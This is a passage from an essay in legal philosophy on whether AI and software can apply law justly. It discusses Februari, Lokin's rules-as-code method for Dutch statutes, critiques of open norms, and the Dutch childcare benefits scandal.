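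The experiment also did not test an open norm like those in Dutch law. A Dutch judge who sets aside a contract term as unacceptable by the standard of reasonableness and fairness is following the Civil Code, so a model that faithfully followed Dutch law would also have to weigh interests. It might do this badly, but that would be a finding about particular models. To justify the word "cannot", Februari needs a reason that would still hold for better models.

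### Whether a machine can make a just decision

The moral community is meant to supply that reason. Suppose a language model had set the notice period at three months, on the grounds a good judge would have given. The borrower would have the same time to move her animals, and it is hard to see how the result would wrong her. Februari says that machines cannot make just decisions, but it does not follow that their decisions are unjust. A hailstorm that ruins one farmer's crop and spares the neighbour's is neither just nor unjust. Nor does caring about people guarantee just decisions, since the people who built SyRI belonged to the moral community and some of them presumably cared about their fellow citizens.

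One could reply with Hildebrandt's point that an accurate forecast of a judgment does not justify it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, adds that such a forecast comes from correlations, for instance between patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than from the rationales that a valid judicial decision needs. Posner likewise doubts that a model's written reasons are what produced its decision. But he also sees a gap between how judges justify their decisions and how they reach them. Courts of appeal mostly deal with this by examining the written reasons rather than the judge's psychology, and they could examine a model's reasons in the same way.

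Februari's argument is stronger as a claim about legitimacy. A judge lives under the law she applies, and she can be ashamed of a decision or have to defend it to people she will meet again. None of this is true of a model, however good its answer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a US appeals court quoted Senator Grassley's remark that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and warned against letting the public think that judges outsource theirs. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) similarly argues that legitimate interpretation takes more than putting words on a page, which any computer can do, and that supporters of language models do not yet have a plausible account of what else it takes.

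However, people can also choose to give an AI system authority. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for settling disputes, and two merchants who agree to use such a system for a cheap and quick answer do no wrong to anyone. A parliament could try to give a similar system authority over small claims. Februari's separation of law from democracy helps him respond to this case, because on his view a majority's wish for machine judges would not make their decisions just. His argument is most convincing for courts and agencies that citizens cannot avoid.

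Replacing a judge with a machine may change something even where nobody is wronged. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* questions the assumption that the legal system would not change significantly as long as outcomes and justifications stayed the same. As an example of what would change, Posner describes a case that could go either way, in which he wants a human "to flip the coin so we can argue about it". People can argue about a machine's coin toss too, as they did about SyRI, but then they argue with one another about whether to keep the machine, and none of them made the decision.

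If the missing element is a person who answers for the decision, human review can supply it, but only if the reviewer reads the file, hears the borrower and is free to decide otherwise. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports on a test of language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models averaged 72 percent on factual correctness and under 40 percent on legal reasoning. Models have improved since, but one comment from the judges who assessed the answers, "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", still applies to any reviewer in a hurry.

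Posner expects judges to rely on AI behind the scenes without always admitting it. One federal appellate judge disclosed that he had asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Because he told his readers, they could dispute the method. Pruss and Allen dispute this use of language models in general, arguing that it underscores the discretionary choices a judge makes in finding a text's ordinary meaning. Reporting those choices leaves a judge open to challenge in a way that quietly copying an answer does not.

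Review is harder to arrange for decisions made in bulk, because officials could not rehear, for example, every child benefit decision that software makes. On a literal reading of Februari, none of those decisions is just, even when a parent receives exactly what the statute promises. More plausibly, the legislature made the moral judgment when it set the rule, and the computer only applies that rule. A person then has to step in where the rule leaves something open or gives a result that nobody would defend, provided the agency can find those cases.

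## Objections from defenders of law written for software and from critics of open norms

An agency that makes hundreds of thousands of decisions cannot rely on chance to find the hard cases, so somebody has to work out beforehand where a statute calls for judgment. Lokin wants lawyers and programmers to do this for every statute that computers will carry out. She does not mention Februari in her lecture, though she cites van Ommeren's response to him. Like him, she fears that the legislature is losing control and putting the rule of law at risk, but her remedy is to write the law with the software in mind.

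She argues that the welfare state brought so many rules and recipients that officials can't apply the rules by hand, and that using computers stopped being a choice long ago. If she is right, the choice is between software whose makers read the statute carefully and recorded how they read it, and software whose makers did not. Carelessly made software has done damage. UWV, the agency that pays disability benefits, made mistakes for years in deciding who was entitled to them and how much they should get. The Dutch Court of Audit found in 2025 that UWV's software applied some rules wrongly and that one system had not been updated to reflect changes in the law. Lokin notes that UWV's quality controls showed no sign that lawyers, case workers and programmers had translated the statute together.

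### From statute to code, step by step

The Dutch form of rules as code is called *wendbare wetsuitvoering*, roughly "agile implementation of law". The tax authority developed it, partly because the yearly tax plan usually contains some fifty measures that have to work by the next tax year. The method goes as follows:

1. Lawyers, case workers and programmers take the statute apart, provision by provision, into powers, entitlements, duties, conditions and the data each one needs.
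2. They write down every interpretation they make, with a link to the article it belongs to.
3. They mark the places where the statute leaves room, so that the responsible body can decide how to fill them in.
4. They write the conditions in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that people can read and a computer can process.
5. They run concrete cases through these rules, and a tool called ALEF then converts the rules into software.

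Lokin demonstrates this with an article of the Participation Act, the Dutch social assistance statute. A municipality may pay a supplement to a person aged 21 or older but below pension age who has had a low income for a long time, has no assets that count and has no prospect of earning more. It must consider the person's circumstances, including her abilities and her efforts to improve her income, and it must refuse anyone who received the supplement in the previous twelve months. The age limit and the twelve months are easy to encode. "A long time" and "no prospect" are open norms. Before software can apply them, the municipality has to define them objectively in policy rules (*beleidsregels*), published rules explaining how an agency will use its powers. Where that is impossible or undesirable, Lokin says, software should not make the decision.

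The RegelSpraak version contains a placeholder for the person's circumstances. One condition is that the municipality has judged the supplement necessary in view of those circumstances. An official makes that judgment and enters the outcome, and the software handles the rest. This is a better answer to Februari than any general defence of automation because, unlike the imaginary program for notice periods, the RegelSpraak version does not calculate what the official has to decide.

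Lokin also rewrites the article so that the conditions stand together in one list, and she says the meaning stays the same. It nearly does, but where the act has "21 years or older", her version has a garbled phrase, literally "older is 21 years". A hurried reader could correct this to "older than 21" and so exclude applicants who are 21. A small slip in tidying a text can therefore change the rule, though a test case with a 21-year-old would expose this one, which supports the method.

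Most of her proposals concern the legislature. The analysis now starts only after the lower house has passed a bill and the text is fixed. She would start it during drafting, and have the justice ministry's lawyers help the drafting teams instead of reviewing finished bills. A public file would record how each provision becomes a specification, down to the policy rules, and would be updated when the law is amended. Agencies would have to adopt policy rules for powers they exercise through software, and she wants similar openness about the rules and models that select people for checks. Parliament would have to apply a digital test that is now optional. She also wants more members of parliament, because the number of seats has stayed the same since 1956 while the population has grown from 11 million to more than 18 million.

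Unlike van Eck and colleagues, Lokin does not want to give decision rules a legal status of their own. She thinks a law can be made only once and the software must follow it. Februari could agree with the New Zealand researchers she quotes, who call computer models of statutes "only interpretations of the law", which people must always be able to challenge.

Februari would object more to Denmark's approach. Since July 2018 Danish ministries have had to test bills against seven principles, including the use of objective criteria and unambiguous terms. A government secretariat checks the drafts, and ministries follow 80 percent of its recommendations. Lokin likes the broad political agreement behind this policy and would try for a similar one in the Netherlands, because an ordinary statute on how to legislate could not bind later legislatures. But she worries that the Danish emphasis on automation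 will leave statutes too little room for weighing interests. From Februari's point of view, this is the most serious drawback of rules as code. If drafters leave out an open norm because software can't handle it, nobody can appeal to it later, however well the agency documents its code.

### Who decides what the statute means

Lokin concedes that nobody currently knows whether the legislature, the minister or the agency is responsible for the interpretation that goes into the software, or what that interpretation means for the judge. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, a chapter for Hildebrandt's COHUBICOL project, addresses the same problem by ranking tools according to how far they intrude on legal meaning. At the harmless end, drafters tag where a section begins and ends, which doesn't limit what anyone can argue. Further along, software checks a draft for contradictions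 and for references to provisions that do not exist. People can still dispute the resulting text, but it contains fewer mistakes.

When somebody fixes in advance what the words mean, people lose what Diver calls "the capacity to disagree about what they ought to mean". He adds that any rule can be formalised, so it does not help much to ask which rules suit a computer. One has to ask how somebody formalises a rule, who decides, and who has to live with the result. Even a benefits calculator without legal force can acquire authority if people treat its answers as the law.

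Lokin's method explains well how to translate legislation into software, but leaves largely to further research who decides what an open term means. Suppose a municipality's policy rule defines "a long time" as five years, and a woman applies after four and a half years. Legally, that definition is one reading of the statute and ranks below it. Dutch administrative law requires an agency to depart from its own policy rule where special circumstances would make the result disproportionate. But if the software rejects her application, no official considers her circumstances until she objects. Few people object, so in practice the municipality's reading settles nearly every case.

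Of Februari's three losses, the method best repairs the loss of contestation. The woman can see the five years, find the article they interpret and argue that the reading is wrong, which nobody flagged by SyRI could do. But being able to read the rules may not help someone harmed by wrong data. Lokin describes a tenant who lost his rent allowance because a stranger had registered at his address. The statutes let agencies depart from the register, but agencies often stick to it. Even if the tenant proves that the stranger never lived there, the correction is not retroactive, so he could still be out of pocket.

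Officials still exercise judgment where there is a placeholder and the agency employs enough people to fill it in. Elsewhere, the people who write the policy rules exercise it. They can at least be held to account, unlike an unknown programmer, but they also decide before hearing anyone. The recorded links help the law develop once a court has rejected a reading, because the agency can see which code it has to change, but they do not bring the case to court.

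### The case against open norms

Pauline Westerman, a legal philosopher in Groningen, thinks that lawyers expect too much of open norms. Her 2003 inaugural lecture, reprinted in van Lochem and Schuyt's *Een verbaasde rechtsfilosoof tussen nijvere juristen* (2024), predates Februari's argument, but he still has to answer it. She argues that with a rule, a judge knows which facts matter. A judge who relies only on circumstances, consequences and fairness has to consider every circumstance, foresee every consequence and then choose between aims on which citizens disagree. Westerman agrees with the lawyer Barendrecht that vague norms make a farce of the duty to give reasons, since nobody can check how the judge reached the result. She also recalls Franz Neumann's 1937 warning that the general clauses then spreading through German law led to arbitrary decisions and made law a tool of the state.

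Reasonableness and fairness is the sort of norm Westerman has in mind, but her lecture also contains the best reply. She says a judge who starts from a rule only has to notice that it gives a bad result in the case at hand, and can then make an exception. The court in the notice-period case did much the same when it departed from the agreed two weeks. Westerman compares rules to Lady Justice's blindfold, which she thinks a judge should wear but sometimes peek out from under. Software that only runs fixed rules cannot make such exceptions, so her argument for rules does not extend to executable code.

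Her later criticism of goal-setting legislation is harder for Februari to accommodate. In 1996 a Dutch act replaced some five hundred rules for care institutions with a duty to provide "responsible care", to pursue a policy for achieving it and to report on the results. Acts like this leave managers, inspectors, insurers and professional bodies to fill in the norm with protocols and targets, which people obey even though parliament never debated them. Port companies spent 400 million euros on escape routes because they mistook an inspectorate's guidance for a binding rule. Derk Bonthuis, writing in the van Lochem and Schuyt collection, sees the same weakness in climate law. After the Urgenda judgment, he argues, the state mostly made calculations, and it met its emissions target partly by luck, because of the pandemic.

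Such a norm stays open only until a lower office makes it specific, and the nurse on the ward gets a checklist. Westerman adds that the targets often come from comparing institutions and asking for slightly more than the average. Targets set this way are close to data-driven norms, even without AI. Februari's defence of open language therefore works for norms that a court applies between parties, with reasons that others can challenge, but not for every vague phrase in a statute, some of which would be better as rules.

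Other critics distrust the people who apply the norms. In *Liever kunstmatige intelligentie dan het willekeurige maatwerk van menselijke rechters*, the science journalist Jaspers (2025) complains that judges interpret arbitrarily and go looking for mitigating circumstances, and he wants them to tailor their rulings less to individual cases. He does not name Februari either, and he gives no figures on how much judges differ. He had ChatGPT overturn a ruling about a newspaper column, but by his own account it misidentified the sentence the court had ordered the newspaper to correct. Posner's experiment on choice of law, in which judges reached inconsistent results, is better evidence for Jaspers's complaint than his own column.

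The complaint has force, because two borrowers in the same position should not get different notice periods from different judges. Courts publish their reasons and higher courts review them, which partly answers the complaint because people can discover and challenge such differences. But consistency guarantees less than Jaspers assumes. Judges can treat everybody equally badly, as Dutch administrative judges did for years in the childcare benefits cases.

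### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and pay part of the costs themselves. For years the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share. Suppose a year of childcare cost 12,000 euros, the benefit was 10,000 and the mother could prove payments of 11,500. She would owe about 417 euros if the benefit were reduced in proportion to the proven costs, but 10,000 under the all-or-nothing reading. Many families ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros.

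The statute was partly to blame. It made parents liable for a reclaimed amount "in full", and it had no hardship clause. But the rule that a small gap in the payments cancelled the whole entitlement was not in the statute. It was the officials' interpretation, and the highest court for these cases, the judicial division of the Raad van State, accepted it. Its judges were producing the "robot-like equality" that the same institution's advisers were warning about at the time, and they did so in reasoned judgments written in natural language.

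The tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications to check. Lokin gives this model as an example of a data-driven algorithm. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as an indicator of risk. Investigators also picked out whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency those parents used, and officials stopped payments before examining each family's case, although neither the statute nor the model required them to do this.

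Nobody can say what share of the harm each of these causes produced, because they acted on the same families one after another. If the tax authority had chosen its checks at random, that discrimination would have ended, but other families would have faced the same ruinous claims. If the statute had been read proportionately, the model would still have discriminated, but many of the parents it picked out would have received a modest bill. The selection therefore largely determined which families suffered, while the severity of the harm depended largely on how the statute was read. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised the legislature and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority.

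On 23 October 2019 the judicial division changed its reading of the law. A parent who could prove part of the costs now had a right to a proportionate benefit, and the tax authority could reduce its claim after weighing the consequences for her. No new statute had prompted the change. This is good evidence for Februari's view, since the judges could correct the law by reading the same text differently. But the harsh rule had also come from interpretation, which then kept it in place for years, and that is awkward for him. Public debate, which Februari counts as part of law, probably contributed to the correction. The national ombudsman had published a critical report in 2017, and journalists and a few members of parliament had kept pressing the tax authority.

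Lokin's method would have recorded the all-or-nothing reading as an interpretation, and a test case with 500 euros missing would have shown its effect before any parent received a claim. But someone would still have had to find that effect unacceptable. Ministers and parliament wanted a hard line on fraud at the time, and judges let the claims stand even when they had actual parents before them. Better documentation would only have allowed critics to start earlier.

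In his essay in the van Lochem and Schuyt collection, van Lochem admits that there would probably have been far fewer victims if the judges had cared less about the rules and more about the parents. The Supreme Court was also strict in another case in June 2019, when it accepted the refusal of a tax credit to a mother who had no registered address because she had fled a violent partner. Van Lochem still defends Westerman's plea for rules. Since the scandal, several Dutch legal scholars have called for a more responsive government, and one of them has called for lawyers who act as the citizen's friend. Van Lochem fears that a parent who settles things with a kind official at the kitchen table will get as a favour something she used to have a right to.

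The 2019 rulings avoided that danger because they gave parents a statutory claim they could take to court. In 2020 parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits act, twenty years after Zouridis proposed such clauses.
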